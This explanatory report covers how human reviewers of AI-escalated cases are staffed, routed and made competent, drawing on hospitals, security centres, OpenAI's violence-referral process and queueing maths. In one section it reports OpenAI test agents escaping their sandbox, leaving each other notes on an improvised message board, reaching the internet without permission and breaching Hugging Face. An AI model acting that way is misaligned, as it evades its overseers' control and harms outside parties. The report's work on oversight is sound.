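# Who reviews the cases that AI systems escalate to people: staffing, routing and reviewer competence

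## What is an oversight queue, and what must its reviewers be able to do?

An oversight queue is the waiting list of cases that an automated system has passed to people for a decision, together with the rules for who takes which case and when. Passing a case on is called escalation, whether software or a junior colleague does it. The person who then decides is the reviewer, whatever their job title. Companies that run AI chatbots and agents keep these queues for conversations and actions that their software should not settle alone. Social media platforms, hospitals and computer security teams had similar queues long before, and much of the evidence on how such queues work comes from those fields.

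AI policies often promise "a human in the loop". The phrase doesn't specify who that human is, whether they are at work when a case arrives, or whether they understand what they are reading.

### One case, from flag to decision

Suppose a user writes to an AI chatbot in Portuguese late on a Saturday night, asking how to store a toxic pesticide. Over the next half hour, the user asks what the pesticide gives off when it burns, and then how air moves through an underground station. At ten past midnight, a monitor, a second program that scores conversations for danger, flags the exchange as a possible chemical attack.

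Software now triages and routes the case. Triage sorts cases by urgency or type before anyone reviews them in full, and routing assigns each case to a reviewer or group of reviewers. The rule here puts chemical cases near the top of the queue and sends Portuguese cases to reviewers who read Portuguese. The case then waits fifty minutes. The length of the wait depends heavily on utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that arriving cases take up.

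A first-line reviewer opens it at one in the morning. First-line reviewers see a case first; they are usually generalists, who close it or pass it on. Most of her cases are false alarms, flagged cases that turn out to need no action, and this user has mentioned running a pest-control firm. But the station bothers her, so she escalates the case to a specialist reviewer, someone with training in the subject, language or system that the case concerns. The specialist, a chemist, can think of no pest-control job that would call for the last few questions, so he suspends the account. Neither reviewer finds out whether the user meant any harm.

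### Five ways for the review to fail

Change one detail at a time and the same case goes wrong, with a person still nominally in charge.

Suppose the monitor's chemical label is new and nobody reviews the cases it flags, because the chemists and the general safety team each assume the other handles them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to designate particular people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. Even that may not be enough. In a hiring example they worked through, two formally designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other.

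A review team may have a chemist who works only Monday to Friday, which leaves no one to judge chemistry cases at the weekend. Large platforms solve this problem for languages by using reviewers in different time zones. Meta's *People behind our review teams* gives the example of a Tagalog post reported in the middle of the night in the Philippines, which goes to a Tagalog speaker there or in another time zone. This is harder to arrange for chemists who can judge an attack plan, because they are scarcer than Tagalog speakers. When no reviewer with the right skill is available, a case may be transferred from queue to queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes the software Facebook used to simulate its review system, mentions transfers made for this reason.

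A reviewer can also be present and conscientious but lack the expertise to judge the case. If the first-line reviewer had not seen why the station mattered, she would have accepted the pest-control story and closed the case. This failure is hard to spot afterwards, because the log would contain a name, a time and a verdict, just as it would after a good review.

Lack of time or information produces the same result even in a knowledgeable reviewer. She might see the flagged message but not what happened in the half hour before it, or have only forty seconds per case. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators, many of whom found that the queue did not show them enough to decide. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

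Finally, the chemist may reach the right view but be unable to act on it, because only a manager can suspend accounts and the manager is asleep. Security teams have written rules for this problem. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends that executives sign a charter setting out the team's authority, and that staff define escalation paths before any incident.

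The remedies are largely different. More training does not make an off-duty chemist available, and adding night staff does not give reviewers the ability to suspend an account.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more general account. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, ask what a person needs in order to achieve it, and arrive at four conditions. A person's oversight is effective, on their definition, if and only if that person has all four:

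- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives none, and neither does a workplace that ignores the reviewer's verdicts by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each available action would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose any course of action open to them and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this, and so can work so dull that any normal mind would wander.
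- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so how much is enough depends on the setting. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this reasoning, if the chemist could not suspend the user's account, he is not responsible for what the user did next, and a company that names him as its safeguard cannot fairly blame him.

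Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They reason that being competent at a task means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. The definition is tidy but awkward for anyone who has to staff a queue. Epistemic access depends on the particular case and when the person reviews it, whereas competence carries over from one case to the next, so a manager can test for it before drawing up the roster.

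Sterz and colleagues sort the influences on oversight into the design of the system, the individual and the working environment. Causal power comes mostly from design and the organisation, though training and subject expertise can add to it. Epistemic access depends on both the information on the screen and the reviewer's understanding of it. For example, a physician with long experience of a disease is better able to notice that a system has misdiagnosed it. Self-control and fitting intentions are states of the person, but exhaustion and the design of the job affect both. The reviewer's other duties also matter. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and guard against unfair selection has a reason to be less strict about the second task, and a product manager who reviews flags on their own product would have a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight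 of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out bad ones.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues expect it to damage epistemic access, self-control and intentions. They expect it to be most likely with a system that usually works well, because people then have good reason to focus their attention elsewhere.

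All this rests on argument rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues concede that some of their links between working conditions and effectiveness need a good deal of empirical research. Their definition also has a gap. It describes a person who is overseeing something, so it covers missing knowledge, information and authority well but is little help when nobody is assigned to a queue or a shift. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, partly close this gap by making explicit assignment part of their own account of oversight. Neither framework provides a way to work out staffing levels, such as how many chemists a company needs on a Saturday night.

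### How three older fields arrange their reviewers

Platforms sort content moderation, the checking of posts against their rules, by subject and language. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each reviewer has a queue of posts. Posts that need context go to teams with the relevant expertise, who can escalate to subject experts on the operations or policy staff, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) explains that when a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a queue that fits their skills and assigns them the case with the highest value, which depends on predicted views, predicted severity and review time. First-line training is short compared with medical training, with a minimum of 80 hours with a live instructor, followed by practice on a copy of the review system, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*.

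This arrangement is shrinking. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of the work and that it would rely less on outside contractors. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta plans to give AI more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year. By November, a Meta employee was telling the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be accurate, since AI could do well on average and still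 do badly on the hardest posts. Meta says it will keep people for the most complex and consequential decisions. If it does, its human queue will look more like an AI company's than it did in 2021, when Makhijani and colleagues were writing about thousands of reviewers.

Hospitals route by severity. British wards use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) matches each range of scores to a kind of responder. At 1 to 4 points, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate. At 5 or more, the nurse calls for a clinician or team competent in acute illness, and at 7 or more, for a team with critical care skills, including advanced airway management. Under the College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), someone competent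 should assess a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes, and one with 7 or above within 30. Hospitals should guarantee that competence round the clock, and staff should record the time of the response and the responder's grade. In practice, staff fail to escalate in 10% to 50% of cases, according to estimates cited in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*. In content moderation, Makhijani and colleagues also describe time limits, in the form of service level agreements that cap how long Facebook's system may take to review a case.

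A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Its analysts usually work in tiers. Tier 1, often junior, triages alerts; Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 passes up; Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for attackers that no alert has caught (*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, 2025). MITRE notes that no two centres are organised exactly alike.

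Security alerts rarely signal a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst there who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of such a reviewer. A useful measure is sensitivity, the share of truly harmful or dangerous cases that a reviewer recognises, which would be zero for this analyst. Receiving many alerts, most of them false alarms, can also cause alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts.

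### Where the comparison with AI oversight holds, and where it is weak

Unlike the chemist, who never learned whether he was right, hospitals can often find out. *Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest* reviewed every cardiac arrest on the wards of a Nottingham hospital trust over two and a half years to establish whether the patient's vital signs had given warning, whether the early warning score had triggered, and whether an urgent assessment had followed. Some questions remain open even when outcomes are known. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review, found only low-certainty evidence that the scores reduce deaths in hospital.

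Security teams learn of a breach late, if at all. *CORTEX* (2025) quotes an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, an average that excludes breaches nobody discovers. In content moderation, there may be no later event that shows whether a verdict was right, so the verdict itself is treated as the right answer. The mathematical model in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* assumes that a human reviewer sees a post's true severity. This assumption makes it easier to design a queue, but the model can't be used to judge reviewers because it treats them as infallible. Facebook has combined several reviewers' decisions statistically to estimate how often each errs, which works less well when the whole team tends to make the same mistakes.

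AI oversight is mostly at this end of the scale. One way around the difficulty is for managers to measure reviewers with planted test cases, which have known right answers and are added to the queue unannounced. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) takes a related approach, using synthetic attacks to evaluate security centres.

Harm also develops at different speeds. A violating post does more damage with every view while it waits for review, and Facebook can forecast views and rank cases accordingly. Hospital staff have perhaps half an hour to respond to a deteriorating patient. AI cases have no typical pace. An AI agent with access to a company's servers could do its damage in seconds, so human review would come too late unless the software paused the agent first. The man with the pesticide might be weeks from acting, or might never act. AI companies can adopt the hospitals' practice of fixing a deadline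 for each level of danger, but not the specific deadlines of 30 and 60 minutes.

The medical comparison is weakest in one respect: patients, unlike intruders, are not trying to beat the score. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity rating, which leaves blind spots that a capable attacker can use. Meta says that scammers and drug sellers constantly change their tactics. A chatbot's users can reword a request until the monitor stops flagging it, or hide one serious conversation among hundreds of harmless ones that look alarming. An AI system that had learned to conceal its conduct would be another adversary. Hospital findings about tired staff or missing skills should apply reasonably well to AI oversight, but hospital alert thresholds are less likely to, because they were not designed to withstand someone who knows where they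 are set.

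## Who reviews escalated cases at AI companies?

OpenAI has publicly explained how it reviews ChatGPT conversations that suggest a user may hurt someone. The explanation is spread across two blog posts and a letter to the Canadian government, and it changed between 2025 and 2026. Between the two posts, a user whose account OpenAI had already banned killed eight people in Canada.

### How OpenAI reviews threats of violence

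According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), when users seemed to be planning to harm others, software sent their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies". The team could ban accounts. If its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer people who seemed likely to harm only themselves.

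Training in usage policies prepares a reviewer to decide whether a conversation breaks the rules, which is different from judging whether the user is likely to attack someone. The post doesn't mention any reviewers trained to make that second judgment. It does mention more than 90 physicians, but they advised OpenAI on its general approach to users in distress.

By April 2026 the path was longer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes these stages:

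1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. They include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones.
2. "Trained personnel" read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, treat it as a violation or escalate it.
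3. A limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, gets a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. If OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

OpenAI adds that mental health and behavioural experts "help us assess difficult cases". They are the closest this system has to specialist reviewers, while the trained personnel are first-line reviewers. That wording doesn't specify whether the experts decide cases or only advise on them, or whether they read the whole conversation or a colleague's summary.

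The expertise of first-line reviewers matters even when experts back them up, because the experts can assess only the cases that reach them. Suppose the software flags 90% of dangerous conversations, first-line reviewers pass on 70% of those, and investigators with expert help recognise 95% of what they receive. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 60%, of the dangerous conversations. Perfect experts would raise that only to 63%, whereas first-line reviewers who passed on 90% would raise it to 77%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's two posts don't include real ones.

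If OpenAI's software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent. Staff also hear appeals against bans, but OpenAI doesn't say whether appeals go to someone other than the original reviewer.

The number of reviewers is unclear. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up". A woman it calls Sarah felt that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI also describes a "small team", but it has not said that the reviewers are falling behind. Neither phrase gives a headcount, and falling behind doesn't show how large the team is, because a team of any size can fall behind if enough cases arrive.

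These reviewers are easily confused with people who read users' chats to improve AI models. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts for this purpose, including some that contain sensitive personal information. Improving models is a different job from deciding whether a user is dangerous, so the number of people doing it doesn't show how many cases safety reviewers can handle.

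### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide, as part of a single review, whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026).

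OpenAI banned the account that month, but its staff disagreed about whether to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the case had not met OpenAI's bar for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

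On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and younger stepbrother. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that she then went to a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, where she killed a teacher and five pupils aged 12 or 13 and injured 27 other people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack.

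OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after the police published her name. Its system for spotting banned users who return had failed to detect her. The ban had therefore done little to stop her, and it may have made her harder to watch, because once reviewers close an account, they see nothing more from its owner unless the software detects that person's next one.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, and O'Leary wrote to them two days later. She said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might be about to commit violence without discussing a target, means and time. She said that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under the new protocol. She also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better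 detection of returning offenders, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the software flags violent activity.

By September, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from affected families and one from British Columbia, which alleges that the company could have prevented the killings. Dupré also cites a Mother Jones investigation that found Van Rootselaar had discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for months.

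### Better reviewers or a lower threshold?

OpenAI changed both the reviewers and the rule, and O'Leary's letter gives only the combined effect, so it doesn't establish that experts catch what generalists miss.

| | Threshold of June 2025 | More flexible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of June 2025 | No referral (what happened) | Unknown |
| Reviewers with expert help | Unknown | Referral, according to O'Leary |

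The reported debate gives some evidence about the unknown cells. Some employees recognised the danger in June 2025 without the new experts, and wanted to call the police. With a looser rule, they might well have won the argument. An expert under the old rule could have been just as worried but would still have had to agree that the user had named no target or date. On this evidence, the threshold probably explains more of the difference than the reviewers do.

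That conclusion is tentative. An expert might have noticed signs of imminence in the messages that everyone else overlooked, or had more influence with management. The two changes are also hard to separate in principle, because mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped OpenAI rewrite the criteria. Their knowledge may have affected the outcome through the criteria, without any expert reading the case.

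Senior managers made the decision about whether to contact the police, so they were the real reviewers on that question. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes a separate stage for managers. The April post explains who assesses a case and then says "we notify law enforcement", without specifying who makes the final decision. If managers still do, better-qualified reviewers below them might change the advice without changing the decision.

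O'Leary's claim about what OpenAI would do today was made after everyone involved knew the outcome, and the company had strong reasons to show that it had fixed the problem. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those of similar users who never hurt anyone, and give them to reviewers who didn't know which was which. Some reviewers would have expert help and some would not, and each group would apply both the old threshold and the new, looser one. The results would fill in the table and show how many harmless people OpenAI would report to the police under the new threshold, which a single case can't show.

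O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by 10 February, reviewing old bans might have led the company to refer this one to the police in time. She does not mention such a review in her letter. Companies that loosen a threshold usually think about future cases, but people whose cases are closed may still be dangerous.

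### What 200 referrals can and cannot show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. The company announced the figure on 30 October without specifying the countries, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, or how many users and conversations the referrals came from (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

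The total number of referrals is little help in judging the reviewers without the number of cases they reviewed. They referred one case in ten if they read 2,000, but one in a thousand if they read 200,000. A rise in referrals could come from a looser threshold, more users, more sensitive software, extra staff working through a backlog, or more violent users. Reviewers could even be catching a smaller share of dangerous cases than before, if the number of those cases grew faster than the number of referrals.

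To judge accuracy, OpenAI would need to know how many cases were reviewed, how many of the people it referred were a real danger, and how many dangerous people its reviewers dismissed. The police may eventually provide part of the answer about referrals. Wrongly dismissed cases are much harder to count, because they come to light only if something terrible happens or someone reviews them again.

OpenAI claimed that the referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news stories in support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to the account Rijo relays, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to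 stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the start of the quarter whose referrals the story was meant to illustrate.

The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's right, the police had to judge his messages without the context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to read. When a referral omits that context, the police have to make the hardest decision with less information than the reviewers had.

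Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This could reduce reviewers' workload, but it could also end conversations that would have given them more evidence, so later referral totals may not be comparable with this one.

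### Who was watching the models?

An AI company also has to review what its own models do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the breach.

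In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where AI agents that were supposed to work separately could leave each other notes. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team repaired the service and the tests resumed.

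According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading that July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the problem as an infrastructure fault, although colleagues had seen it as agent behaviour weeks before. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems within the following week. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert, and connected its agents to the breach the next day, more than seven weeks after the late May observations.

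Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises the episode as OpenAI seeing its models escape and letting the test run. That's fair as a verdict on the company, but it doesn't distinguish who knew what. One team held information that another team needed, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case about a dozen people looked at the same messages and disagreed. A more expert responder on 5 July would have helped only if that person had known about the earlier observations or looked for them.

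Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives warnings about security months before the breach, according to a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. These were general warnings, not flagged cases, but they bear on what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A person who must decide whether to stop a test is in a difficult position if their managers have made clear that they want it finished.

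OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers when a monitor flags a model's action as dangerous or misaligned. For the most severe alerts, the responder is expected to pause whatever the model was doing unless they can show within half an hour of the page that the alert was a false alarm.

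Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, so the activity also stops when the responder is unsure. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The responders had traced the alert to something the agents were really doing, so they could hardly have called it false, and the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. The alert might not have been graded severe, however, because the staff who let the test continue evidently did not think the matter was serious.

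OpenAI's 30-minute deadline happens to match the British hospital guideline for the sickest patients, but the hospital deadline limits how long a patient waits for a competent person, while OpenAI's limits how long a run can continue after a responder is paged. A responder who doesn't understand the alert can still act safely by pausing the run, but someone has to be awake and answering pages. The agents can also carry on for up to half an hour, and OpenAI says it eventually aims to shut them down in severe cases without any human involvement.

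OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if the people who answered it had reached a different conclusion from their colleagues on 27 June.

### When the reviewer is the user

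When AI agents write code or do office work, the reviewer is often the person who set the task. The agent asks permission before it runs a command or sends an email, and the user approves or refuses. Many agents also let users approve classes of action in advance and interrupt the agent while it works. This kind of review may not involve a queue, routing or a specialist.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices, and it proposes to delete 400 files as duplicates. She is the best person to judge whether the invoices matter, but she may not know whether the agent's command would also delete files in another folder. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has ample causal power, since one click stops the agent, but she has epistemic access to only half of the question. Her intentions are also mixed, because she wants to go home and the agent is waiting for her answer.

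After months of using an agent, such users may approve more actions in advance because they have learned which ones are routine. They may also interrupt more often because they have learned to recognize the start of a mistake. A newcomer who approves each step looks more careful but may understand less of what they approve, and repeated requests can make anyone less attentive. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A better measure would be how often users stop harmful actions and how often they let them through.

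A company can add reviewers besides the user. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. If a tired engineer approves a mistake, such monitoring gives the company another chance to catch it, as long as somebody is assigned to read what the monitor flags.

### What OpenAI leaves out

Meta publishes a minimum number of training hours for its content reviewers and explains how it covers languages across time zones. OpenAI's two posts on violent threats and O'Leary's letter contain nothing so specific. They leave out:

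- Headcount. "A small team" could be five people or fifty, and without the number of cases as well, nobody outside can estimate the reviewers' utilisation.
- Hours. OpenAI promises to act on imminent threats but does not state when reviewers work or how long a flagged conversation waits.
- Qualifications. Reviewers are "trained on our policies and protocols", for an unspecified number of hours and with no mention of a test at the end. The experts' professions are known only in broad terms.
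- Languages. The Brazilian farmer presumably wrote in Portuguese. Whether a Portuguese speaker or a translation program read his messages first is not public.
- Error rates. Successful appeals would give a rough count of wrongful bans, but OpenAI has not included one. Missed threats would be harder to count, since nobody appeals against being left alone.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. A dangerous user who knew the precise referral threshold could word messages to stay below it, and one who knew the reviewers' rota could choose a time when fewer of them were working. The reviewers' qualifications and their error rates on planted test cases seem less useful to an attacker.

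OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are meant to cover how the company identifies, reviews and responds to harmful content, and how well its safeguards work. But as Rijo points out, OpenAI has not committed to any particular metrics, so it could publish every report without disclosing how many people review escalated cases or how often those reviewers are wrong.

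## How many reviewers does a queue need, and what does overload do to them?

Whether OpenAI's "small team" is big enough depends on how many cases reach it and how long each one takes. Queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) uses those two numbers to give a fair estimate of how long cases will wait. It can't predict how well hurried or tired reviewers will judge them, and the evidence on that is patchier.

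### The staffing arithmetic

The load on a queue is the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time a reviewer spends on each. If 12 cases arrive every hour and each takes ten minutes, reviewers get two hours of work every hour, so the load is 2. Utilisation is the load divided by the number of reviewers, so it is 100% with two reviewers, 67% with three and 50% with four.

If two reviewers have just enough capacity for the average caseload, their backlog tends to grow for as long as the queue runs. Cases arrive unevenly, so a reviewer sometimes sits idle and then gets five cases together. The reviewers have no spare capacity to make up for the idle time.

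The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a case has to wait at all. For c reviewers and a load of a, where a is less than c:

P(wait) = B / (S + B)

B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

Mean wait = P(wait) × handling time / (c − a)

With three reviewers and a load of 2, B is 4 and S is 5, so four in nine cases have to wait. The mean wait across all cases, including those opened at once, is 4/9 × 10 / 1, or about 4.4 minutes.

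| Reviewers | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 4.4 minutes |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 0.9 minutes |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 0.2 minutes |

Waits grow steeply as utilisation nears 100%. If three reviewers get 15 cases an hour instead of 12, utilisation is 83% and the mean wait is 14 minutes. At 17 cases an hour, utilisation is 94% and the mean wait is 54 minutes. Waits also grow when reviewers work more slowly. If the three spent 14 minutes on each of the original 12 cases an hour, the mean wait would be about an hour. A manager who asks a busy team to read more carefully therefore has to add people or accept a much longer queue.

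The mean also doesn't show the longest waits. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, about one case in 45 waits more than half an hour when there are three reviewers, and about one in 2,300 does when there are four.

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. It also assumes that reviewers are identical, that any of them can take any case, and that every case waits until someone takes it. Real queues violate most of these assumptions. A news story or a faulty monitor can produce hundreds of similar cases at once, and reserving one of three reviewers for chemistry leaves two for everything else. These differences mostly lengthen waits, so a manager should usually treat the formula's staffing figure as a minimum.

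### What a stream of alerts does to attention

The formula also treats a reviewer's hundredth case exactly like the first. People may skim the hundredth, or accept whatever the software suggests.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The first was overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they can sort through and too few are useful. The second was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The records covered three and a half years and contained 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

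Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. These falls are relative, so if one clinician accepted 20%, a similar colleague who got one more reminder per visit would accept about 14%. The number of patients or visits a year made no difference. The researchers followed six new reminders over time, and acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of them, which was for flu jabs that patients had probably had elsewhere.

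This favours overload from alerts that come several at a time, many of them useless. It doesn't rule out an effect of long hours, because annual totals are a crude measure and a clinician who sees few patients in a year can still have very busy days. Acceptance also doesn't measure accuracy, since many overrides are correct and nobody checked which of these were. Desensitisation may still affect other alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

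Newer hospital research mostly agrees, though its data are weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained that alerts were irrelevant and badly timed, as well as too numerous. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a survey that measured only fatigue would not reveal a problem.

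AI agents that keep asking for permission create a similar problem, approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as users no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, of 16 AI agent users questioned, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

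Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are probably safe. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the software site Hyrax. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

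The testers' starting point matters more than their steep decline. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning, they would still have let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue from the session can't explain those. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests another cause, which is that prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, which may mean that they pay more attention when they have something readable to judge. These people were users supervising their own agents, so trained reviewers working through a queue might do better.

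### When the AI becomes unreliable

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a queue whose load depends on how well the AI is working. The AI in their model goes through spells of "reliability drift", in which it makes more errors than its risk scores suggest, perhaps because users have started asking about something new. Human review is most valuable during these spells, when demand for it is also most likely to exceed reviewers' capacity.

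Each task in the model arrives with a risk score. Software then lets the AI decide or sends the task to a reviewer, and the best policy is to escalate when:

expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of one review + cost of the extra delay to the queue

Delay does little harm when reviewers are free and more as the backlog grows. The best threshold therefore rises as the queue lengthens, and the software leaves borderline tasks to the AI that it would have escalated on a quiet day. During drift, an error does more harm at any given score, which lowers the threshold. But drift also means more escalations to come, which makes delay more harmful and raises the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls only if the first effect outweighs the second, which they think is typical where errors are very harmful.

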